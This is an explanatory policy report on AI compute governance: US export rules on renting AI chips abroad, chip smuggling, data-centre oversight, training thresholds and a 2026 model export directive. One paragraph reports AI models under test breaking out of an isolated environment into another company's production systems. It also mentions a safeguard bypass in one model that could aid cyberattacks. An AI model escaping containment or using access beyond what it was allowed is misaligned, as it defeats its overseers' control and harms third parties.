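The data centre half of the November 2026 rule is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS gave the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. A company that wants to send AI chips to a foreign data centre has to work through the following steps:

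1. Check the goods. The section covers AI chips in the controlled categories, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. HBM sold separately falls under other rules.
2. Check the site. Any data centre outside the United States counts, even in a close ally.
3. Identify the customers. A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Access through an intermediary counts too.
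4. Add up the compute that all such customers get at the site and at any data centres linked to it. At 12 million TPP or less, section 744.24 does not require a licence.
5. Collect the data centre's own customer checks. If it cannot or will not supply them, the seller must presume that the site is over the limit, unless it can resolve the doubt.
6. Check whether the customers use the compute only for commercial recommender systems. If so, the seller can report this to BIS and ship without a licence under this section.
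7. Otherwise, apply for a licence. BIS decides case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

The second step leaves a large gap, because chips in a US data centre have never been exported. A Chinese company can still rent them in Virginia, for example. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this later. For now, a rule meant to keep compute from Chinese developers may lead some of them to rent it in the United States.

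According to Holland & Knight, BIS also means the word "for" in the third step to cover a non-Chinese customer that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singapore start-up with no Chinese shareholders could therefore bring a site over the limit by selling its model to a Chinese company, and an operator that checks only who signs the contract would miss this.

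Data centres count as "linked" if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if their only connection is digital. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting one Chinese customer's cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

### What 12 million TPP can do

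An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a site crosses the limit with its 758th H100. With B200s, it takes 334 chips, which fit in five 72-chip racks. The more than 2,000 B200s in ByteDance's Norway cluster come to at least 72 million TPP, six times the limit. The 500 racks planned for its Malaysia cluster would have at least 1.3 billion, or 108 times the limit.

To find how much training the limit allows, divide the TPP by the bit length to get operations per second. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of peak speed, because chips wait for data and for each other, and 90 days contain 7.776 million seconds:

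7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

The same chips could do about twice as many operations with 8-bit arithmetic, since TPP counts halving the precision and doubling the speed as equal.

DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. A cluster of 758 H100s would need about five months to do the same work. At 16-bit precision, it would need more than ten years to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, over 200 times what the cluster can do in 90 days. Developers rarely disclose the size of their newest training runs. If the largest have grown fourfold a year since Grok 4, a leading run in December 2026 would take more than 3 × 10^27 operations,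 over a thousand times what the cluster can do in 90 days.

The limit is far below what anyone needs to train a leading model from scratch. It also covers research, the later stages of training and much inference. If one copy of a model runs on 36 chips, 758 H100s can run about twenty copies. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed a single customer more than twice as much each year without a licence.

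A low limit makes it harder to build a large cluster out of small rentals. To assemble 100,000 H100s in pieces just under the limit, a Chinese company would need more than 130 separate data centres with no link between them and no other Chinese customers of any size. Training one model across so many sites would be slow, and the discussion of agreements between states covers how slow. But a low limit also affects small customers. Two Chinese start-ups that each rent 400 H100s at the same site would together put it over the limit, although neither could do much with 400.

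### When the customer changes after delivery

Earlier export controls mostly stopped applying once the buyer received the chip, as long as the chip stayed where it was. Under section 744.24, renting chips to a new customer can require a licence. Suppose an operator in Norway imports 5,000 H100s for a local company, which later gives up 1,000 of them. If ByteDance rents those 1,000, which have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, the operator needs a licence from BIS, even though no chip has moved. BIS treats the change of customer as a "transfer (in-country)", a term export lawyers normally use when goods pass to a new user or are put to a new use within the same foreign country.

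The duty applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that took no part in importing them. Sellers must warn each recipient about it at delivery. BIS has thus extended its authority from a chip's sale to its whole working life, but it relies on operators abroad to notice and report the change.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that BIS confirmed the deadline as 17 February 2027 in guidance issued on 1 December. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". These would limit their supply of new chips, so an operator that received none would keep its machines but fall behind its competitors. That is a serious penalty for a growing cloud company but a mild one for a company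 that built one cluster for one tenant and doesn't plan to build another.

BIS also claims that part of the restriction is not new, because the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's compute. On this reading, a cluster built for ByteDance alone would have needed a licence from the start, even if it was below 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's older advice on cloud services. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, so operators now have to decide whether to disclose deployments that many of them believed were legal.

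### The recommender exemption

BIS exempts compute that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest things such as the next video on TikTok or a product in an online shop. It reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the system does not generate new content and the exporter files a report.

The exemption could be large. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Recommending videos to a billion people takes a great many chips, but the same chips can also train language models, and an operator that rents out whole machines may not be able to tell the difference. The word "exclusively" in BIS's definition would rule out this mixed use, but BIS has to either trust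 the customer's description or demand evidence that many operators do not collect.

### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When it reviews an application, it also looks at how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with US enforcement.

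Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments every month. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their parents, the final destination, the type and number of chips, and their TPP. Licence applications and monthly reports will therefore give BIS a record of new deliveries to these countries. The record will not show who rents the chips afterwards or include chips that arrived before November.

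The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones. Microsoft can bring chips to Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one, even if it has no Chinese customers. Both are still subject to section 744.24. A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, but BIS has exempted the government and certain approved companies.

Washington can add more countries, and it has threatened import restrictions or a worse export status for those that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the government enforces this, it will gain information it lacked about the data centres on its territory.

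### Chips that leave their declared destination

An operator that rents out chips can disconnect a customer in Johor at any time, but once a smuggled chip has reached a data centre in China, neither BIS nor the seller can do much about it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and investigative reports document nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of the range, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The median would raise the share of world compute that Chinese companies own from just over 5% to about 8%, a much larger correction than the earlier estimate for 2024 alone suggested.

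Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over illegal chip exports. According to the US Justice Department, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over exports that included 400 A100s. Those A100s have the TPP of about 126 H100s, so some prosecuted shipments are small compared with Epoch AI's estimate.

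A much larger case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. The prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that many of these went on to China, and that the conspirators set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Supermicro is not a defendant. If the allegation about the dummies is true, inspectors cannot rely on counting the servers in a building, which is one reason for the interest in chips that report their own location.

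The biggest open question concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and Nvidia said in 2025 it had found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 amid allegations of diversion and espionage involving the company. A week after the rule came out, ChinaTalk wrote that President Trump had successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Nobody has proved the allegations in court.

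Comparing chip purchases with electricity supply gives a rough check on where chips might be. At $70,000 a chip, the price in ByteDance's Malaysian deal, $7.5 billion buys about 107,000 Blackwell chips, or some 240,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed was at one point due to rent 68.4 MW from Bridge in Malaysia. By Epoch AI's figures for power use, that could run 47,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were H100s, or 83,000 if they were GB200s. The remaining chips would have to be somewhere else. Megaspeed could have rented other buildings, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling, but investigators can use it to estimate how much more capacity to look for.

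Fines deter large companies better than small ones. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping chipmaking equipment worth $126 million to China through South Korea. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. A reseller with a 20% profit margin would lose money on average under such a fine if BIS caught more than one shipment in ten. But a shell company can close before paying the fine, so only prison sentences or the loss of the goods are likely to deter the people behind it.

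### Disputes over the rental rule

Some lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to regulate renting. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act that would explicitly give it this power, but the bill has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed the new power. BIS now presents the rule as a logical extension of existing controls, arguing that it regulates the chips and that the use of a chip has long been a legitimate reason to require a licence. That argument is strongest for new shipments and weaker for an operator in a third country whose only act is to accept a customer.

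Foreign operators also object to having to investigate their customers' owners, and sometimes their customers' customers, to satisfy another country's government. Lenders have a stake too, since Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that a refused licence could reduce both a data centre's revenue and the value of the chips that secure its loans. BIS can point to the limit of 12 million TPP, the recommender exemption and case-by-case review. It expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. But the number of applications is a poor measure of the burden, because operators that need no licence still have to prove that they have no Chinese customers.

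Hidden ownership is the hardest problem for those checks. BIS wants operators to look for direct and indirect ownership or control, partly so that Chinese companies cannot avoid the rules through spin-offs and restructurings. This would have helped in Norway, where the customer was a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. It would help less with a company whose registered owner is an individual with no visible connection to China. The presumption against data centres that don't answer questions does not solve this, because an operator can answer every question honestly and still be wrong about its customer.

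Critics of the rental rule also repeat an objection to the earlier controls, that Chinese developers will buy Huawei's chips instead. BIS made a similar argument to justify the H200 sales. For the next year or two, however, few of those chips will be available. China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Huawei planned to produce in 2026, and other customers already want Huawei's output. The consultant Paul Triolo told Lin that the rule's effect will vary by developer, with Moonshot and Alibaba relying more heavily on overseas data centres. Analysts in the same article expected Huawei's systems to fill part of the gap by 2027.

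A ban on renting could also encourage smuggling, because a developer that loses access to rented chips may pay more for smuggled ones. Rented chips, by contrast, stay in a country where an operator can cut off access in a crisis. This is a good argument for licensing some rentals, but only if the US government learns something from them or can order the cut-off. Before November it had no regular information about who rented which chips. A licence with reporting conditions would provide that information, and BIS could grant one under the present text.

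### Before the February deadline

Some effects appeared within weeks of the rule, or even before it. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle dropped a deal in early November that would have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years, after US officials had raised concerns. BIS also returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba without a decision. The companies had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but one source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Both forecasts come from unnamed people, and Zhipu's model was already late.

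ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of compute in large clusters. In its model, each 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The share stopped depends on how much the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks through intermediaries. If the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS licenses 30% of that and a fifth of what it refuses leaks through, the rule stops 53% of the total and causes a delay of about six months. If BIS instead licenses 70%, the rule stops 23% and the delay is about two and a half months.

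Nobody outside the government can yet say which is closer, because BIS has published no criteria for approving rentals. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and critics accuse Commerce of stalling earlier action against diversion. The public comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change the threshold or the recommender exemption before existing operators' deadline four weeks later.

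## Overseeing the operators of known data centres

If a government knows where a data centre is and the operator obeys its orders, the government can require much more than the customer checks in the US export rules. It can make the operator identify its large customers, record how much compute they use and disconnect those that break the law. Few governments do this so far. Most AI laws impose duties on model developers, and the laws that apply to data centres mostly concern electricity and water.

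### The operator as an intermediary

Governments already use private companies to supervise other people's activities. Banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and airlines verify passengers' identities and turn some of them away. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose a similar position for companies that provide compute. An operator would have four roles:

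- securing its systems, so that nobody steals a model's weights or shuts down a service on which many others depend;
- keeping records of who its customers are and how much compute they use;
- verifying that large customers are who they claim to be and do what they declared;
- enforcing the rules by limiting or ending a customer's access.

Operators have most of the tools for keeping records and closing accounts, because they need them for billing. Security needs more work, because the usual locks, guards and firewalls stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state hackers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) states that no AI company at the time met the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

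Some operators train their own models, so they have no outside customer to supervise. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal use, since a company could otherwise avoid them by not calling itself a customer.

### What an operator can and cannot see

| Information | Does the operator have it? | What it shows | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, bank details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is paying | Often, for example through a front company |
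| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each processor and its memory | Sometimes | Roughly how many operations it performed | Partly, at some cost in speed |
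| Code, data and model | Normally not | Content and purpose | Not applicable |

An operator can estimate compute from a bill with the same calculation as for the 12 million TPP limit. Heim and colleagues assume 34% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a real job reaches). At that rate, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 16-bit operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10^26 operations in that time needs about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues give around 60,000, which is more than their assumptions require at 16 bits.

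Operators cannot tell from a bill whether a customer is training a model or running one. Besides internet traffic, they can look at power draw and at traffic between machines, because in a large training run thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns. In six interviews with compute providers, Heim and colleagues found that many already collect such data to improve their service. They also cite software that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using records from a cluster at MIT.

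Software that is 95% accurate at identifying training runs covered by the law may not be accurate enough for a regulator. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs are covered runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of them and 5% of the other jobs, it will flag nine or ten covered runs and about 50 other jobs. About five out of six alerts would be false, so an operator would need to question the customer before reporting anything.

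Even perfect classification would not reveal what a model is for. A model that designs medicines and one that designs toxins could draw the same power and produce the same network traffic. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft had always been able to cut off the unit, but it learned the purpose from journalists. It said that it had reviewed its own business records and not the customer's content.

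### One training order, from application to decision

Suppose a developer wants to rent 40,000 H100s for 90 days in a country that requires government approval for any training run above 10^26 operations. The procedure below adds this approval to the checks that Heim and colleagues suggest. No country currently requires the whole procedure.

1. The operator compares the order with a short list of chip configurations that could train a leading model. An order for 40,000 linked H100s is on the list, while nearly all other customers' orders are not.
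2. It checks the developer's company documents, bank details and ultimate owners. For an order this large, it can also commission an investigator's report, as banks do for risky clients.
3. It asks what the chips are for. The developer declares a single training run.
4. It calculates the likely compute, which is 1.05 × 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. The run needs approval.
5. It asks for the approval and confirms it with the regulator. If there is none, the operator refuses the order. Judging whether the run is safe is the regulator's job.
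6. If the operator accepts the order, it compares power, traffic and chip-hours with the declaration throughout the run.
7. If they do not match, it asks for an explanation, and can then slow the work, suspend the account or report the developer.

A developer training a model of 10^26 operations without approval might declare it as five separate models of 2 × 10^25 operations each. The bill would be the same either way, but the network traffic would differ. Five separate models would fit a pattern of five groups of 8,000 chips that exchange no data with each other, so traffic linking all 40,000 chips as a single group would contradict the declaration.

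It is harder to catch a developer that trains for 45 days with one operator and then moves the half-finished model to another, because each operator would see only about 5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want operators to measure the rate of use as well as the total, since 40,000 chips at once would attract attention at either site. The developer could rent 20,000 chips at a time instead, but its run would then take twice as long.

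### Duties for operators or for developers

The developer knows what it is building, what its safety tests found and how to change the model. A regulator has to get this information from the developer, which may have good commercial reasons to conceal bad results. The data centre operator can independently confirm the size and dates of a run and can stop it, but cannot judge a model it has never seen. Heim and colleagues note that an operator cannot single out one model without looking at the customer's code or data, so an order to stop one model may force the operator to disconnect the customer's whole account.

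Operators have their own financial reason not to check customers closely. At $2 an hour for each chip, an operator that refused the order above would lose about $173 million in revenue. A duty to check customers therefore needs a penalty comparable to such losses, or records that a regulator can inspect later.

Belfield proposes phasing in duties for both developers and operators. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval before starting a run. Operators would first report large data centres, then provide anonymised usage reports, and finally admit inspectors. A regulator could then compare a developer's notices with the operator's records.

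### What the laws require

The United States came closest to supervising operators under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Owners of any cluster with more than 10^20 operations per second and fast networking had to report its existence and location. That threshold equals about 101,000 H100s, so a cluster just below it could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in 34 days. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These checks did not cover American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued final rules for either requirement.

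California tried a broader version with SB 1047, which would have required cloud providers to monitor customers and developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) describes how later bills concentrated on transparency by developers. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to report within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such safety frameworks. SB 53 also provides for planning a public computing cluster, but it places no duties on private data centre operators.

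The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, which takes about 3,800 H100s running for 90 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The last duty concerns the data centre but falls on the developer, so a developer that rents its data centre has to pass the duty on to the operator by contract.

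In Congress, the main proposals of late 2026 also concentrate on developers:

- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A planned revision would add audits and disclosures where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.
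- The SAFE AI Act would combine safety frameworks and incident reports with emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
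- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Two other bills do cover data centres, but not the computing inside them. The AI Environmental Impacts Act would require yearly environmental reports from AI sites above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Ratepayer Protection Act would have state regulators consider making sites above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3, but the Senate did not pass it.

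| Measure | Trigger | Who has the duty | Does it touch the data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reporting (lapsed) | 10^20 operations per second | Cluster owner | Yes, existence and location |
| US cloud customer checks (lapsed) | Foreign customers, with reports above 10^26 operations | Cloud provider | Yes, identity and large training runs |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | 10^25 training operations | Developer | Indirectly, through security |
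| California SB 53 | 10^26 training operations | Developer | No duties for private operators |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 training operations | Developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer's revenue and resources | Developer | Sponsors and press describe no such duty |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Developer | Sponsors and press describe no such duty |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model | Developer | Sponsors and press describe no such duty |
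| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million in training compute and $500 million in revenue | Company offering the AI system | Sponsors and press describe no such duty |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act (bill) | 50 MW | Operator | Yes, environmental effects only |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (bill) | 100 MW | State regulators | Yes, grid costs only |

The shutdown powers have a practical gap. The government would send its order to the developer, which can normally carry it out. If the developer refused or had lost control of the model, the order would have to go to the data centre's operator, which would have had no duty to prepare for it.

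The 50 MW size used in the environmental bill is also useful for overseeing AI training. By Epoch AI's power figures, 50 MW can run about 34,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 60,000 H100s. Such a site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two to three and a half months. The reports would therefore give the public a list of nearly all the American sites that matter for large training runs, but would not identify who uses them.

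### What a training threshold misses

A developer can stay below a training threshold and still use an enormous amount of compute, because inference does not count towards it. For example, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold of 10^26, and then deploy it on 100,000 H100s. If each copy needs 36 chips, about 2,800 copies could run at once. Even at a tenth of peak speed, the chips would perform 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, three times the threshold.

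Harm can also occur during inference before a model reaches the public. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models in what it believed was an isolated environment when they broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The breach prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill might not have applied to the breach, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured tests.

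After the first long training run, developers improve a model with smaller data sets and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. California counts the compute used in these later stages together with that of the original run. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do the same when one developer does all the training, but they treat a company that modifies somebody else's model more leniently. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A company could add 9 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 and stay below a third, even though it had used nine times the EU's basic threshold.

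Operators cannot close this gap by themselves because each sees only the training stage that runs on its own machines. A reinforcement-learning job of 10^25 operations looks much the same to an operator whether the starting model took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train.

A threshold set in dollars also exempts larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per H100-hour, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations. If new chips halve the cost of an operation, the same sum buys twice as many. A threshold set in operations has the opposite problem, because more developers can afford to reach it as costs fall.

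One alternative is to make operators report any customer that uses more than a given number of chips at once, whatever the work. That would cover training, later stages and inference. It would also produce reports on weather forecasting and video recommendations, which a regulator would have to filter out.

### The commercial power of hyperscalers

Operators can restrict a developer without a law requiring them to. They decide who gets scarce chips and at what price, and they can write safety conditions into their contracts. Heim and colleagues welcome this kind of self-regulation. But several hyperscalers compete with the developers they host, and some own shares in them, so refusing to serve a developer on safety grounds could also benefit the operator commercially.

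Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, has invested heavily in the company and sells models of its own. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive told US officials in June 2026 about a weakness that an Amazon researcher had found in an Anthropic model. The government restricted the model soon afterwards. Reddie does not suggest that Amazon meant to harm a competitor, but the case shows that a hyperscaler can have considerable influence without disconnecting any machines.

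A developer can protect itself by renting from several companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, then kept a right of first refusal over new capacity until that October. Anthropic also uses several providers, but one of them, SpaceX, is a direct competitor. The Colossus 1 site that Anthropic rents from SpaceX has a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic would struggle to replace that compute at short notice while chips are scarce, and moving work to another type of chip also means rewriting software.

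Operators have no such power over a developer that owns its sites. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, whose parent companies run large data centres themselves, used 52% of the compute of the five largest developers at the end of 2025. Oversight that relied on an independent operator would miss most of it. A regulator would have to send its own auditors and require the parent company to keep the records.

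Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a legal framework under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Every developer would then have an outside operator that could check its declarations. The developer would also depend on that operator for its survival, although the operator would no longer have a competing model to favour. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill, and it doesn't define an AI company.

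### Planning consent, electricity and disclosure

The host state has power over a data centre even if the operator, owner and customer are all foreign. This power is strongest before construction, when the operator still needs land, a building permit and a grid connection. The state can attach conditions to each, including requirements for record-keeping and inspections that it might struggle to impose on a finished site.

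Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for power and land. When it reopened applications in 2022, it offered only a small amount of capacity and chose among applicants based on efficiency and economic benefit. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four applicants, one of them a consortium that included ByteDance. Singapore's controls applied only to its own territory. Much of the construction moved across the strait to Johor, where a single campus now has 473 MW of computing equipment, and the region's compute kept growing.

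American local governments may repeat this on a larger scale. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. It also cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A local moratorium blocks new permits but usually doesn't affect existing sites, so it protects companies that have already built. It also doesn't depend on what a site is for, so if a hospital's servers and a cluster for training the next leading model use the same water, they may face the same ban.

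Once a site is running, the host state can order the utility to disconnect it. This is a crude measure because it cuts off all of the site's customers at once, and backup generators can delay the effect. Some sites also depend less on the grid. Colossus 1, for example, relied heavily on its own gas turbines when it opened in 2024.

Disclosure is cheaper and gives the host state information it can use later. Heim and colleagues mention that the EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic and data storage. About 340 H100s would reach that threshold. The reports do not cover the number of AI chips, but Malaysia's plan of November 2026 would make data centres disclose their GPU imports along with their power use.

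Malaysian officials could check the number of chips a site declares against the power it draws. A site that declares 20,000 H100s should draw about 29 MW when they are busy. If it draws 60 MW, it is either doing a lot of other computing or has undeclared chips. If it draws 10 MW, many of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Officials would still need customer records to find out which tenants use the chips.

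### The US directive of June 2026

In a letter on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence for foreign users of its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it led Anthropic to turn off both models. The reported reason for the order was a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

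Two weeks later, Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards, after most foreign users had been without it for 19 days.

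Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Commerce based the controls on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Neither had previously covered access to a running model. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and foreign customers received only answers. Officials had generally not treated that as an export, for the same reason that they had long allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

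Anthropic carried out the government's order without a data centre operator, disabling two products while its other models kept running. An operator that could not see which model was on which machine would have had to disconnect far more. But ordering a developer to disable a model works only while the developer controls access to it and obeys.

### How dependent states responded

Woodward and Rogoyski recount the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight. They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A model is easier to replace than a satellite network if a slightly weaker one will do, but matching the leading models means keeping up with changes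 every few months, which a navigation signal does not require.

The quickest substitute is an open-weight model running on local chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would fit into the memory of 18 H100s, though serving many users would take more. British and American government testers found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated cyberattack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country that relied on it for cyber defence would have had a noticeably weaker tool. China could also stop its companies from publishing the next version.

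European institutions had started looking for less dependent cloud services before the directive. In October 2025 the European Commission set out five levels of cloud sovereignty for a tender worth up to €180 million.

| Level | Name | Position of companies and law outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sovereignty | Outside companies have exclusive control under foreign law |
| 1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | EU law applies on paper, but outside companies keep exclusive control |
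| 2 | Data sovereignty | EU courts can enforce EU law, but important outside dependencies remain |
| 3 | Digital resilience | Outside companies have only marginal control |
| 4 | Full digital sovereignty | The EU has complete control, with no critical outside dependency |

Public buyers can use the levels to require more than a server on European soil. An American hyperscaler's data centre in Frankfurt is on European soil, but its parent company must still obey US government orders. A service at level 3 would be much harder for the US government to switch off.

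They would not have restored access to Fable 5, because even the most sovereign data centre in Europe cannot run a model that the developer has withdrawn. Level 4 also looks out of reach for large AI services, because a strict reading of it rules out any data centre that depends on Nvidia for its chips and on TSMC to make them.

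## Checking compliance with an agreement between states

Oversight of data centres usually relies on a government that wants to know what its operators are doing. If two rival states, such as the United States and China, agreed to limit AI development and each suspected the other of cheating, they could not rely on this, because either government could order its operators to hide a training run as easily as to report one. The checks therefore have to work against a state with money, police and intelligence services, and each side has to be able to trust the results.

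No such agreement exists. Much of the detailed work on how to check one comes from groups that want governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, above all the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. These groups have a reason to present checking as feasible, but they also supply much of the evidence of its weaknesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), provides a complete draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations.

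### Three problems

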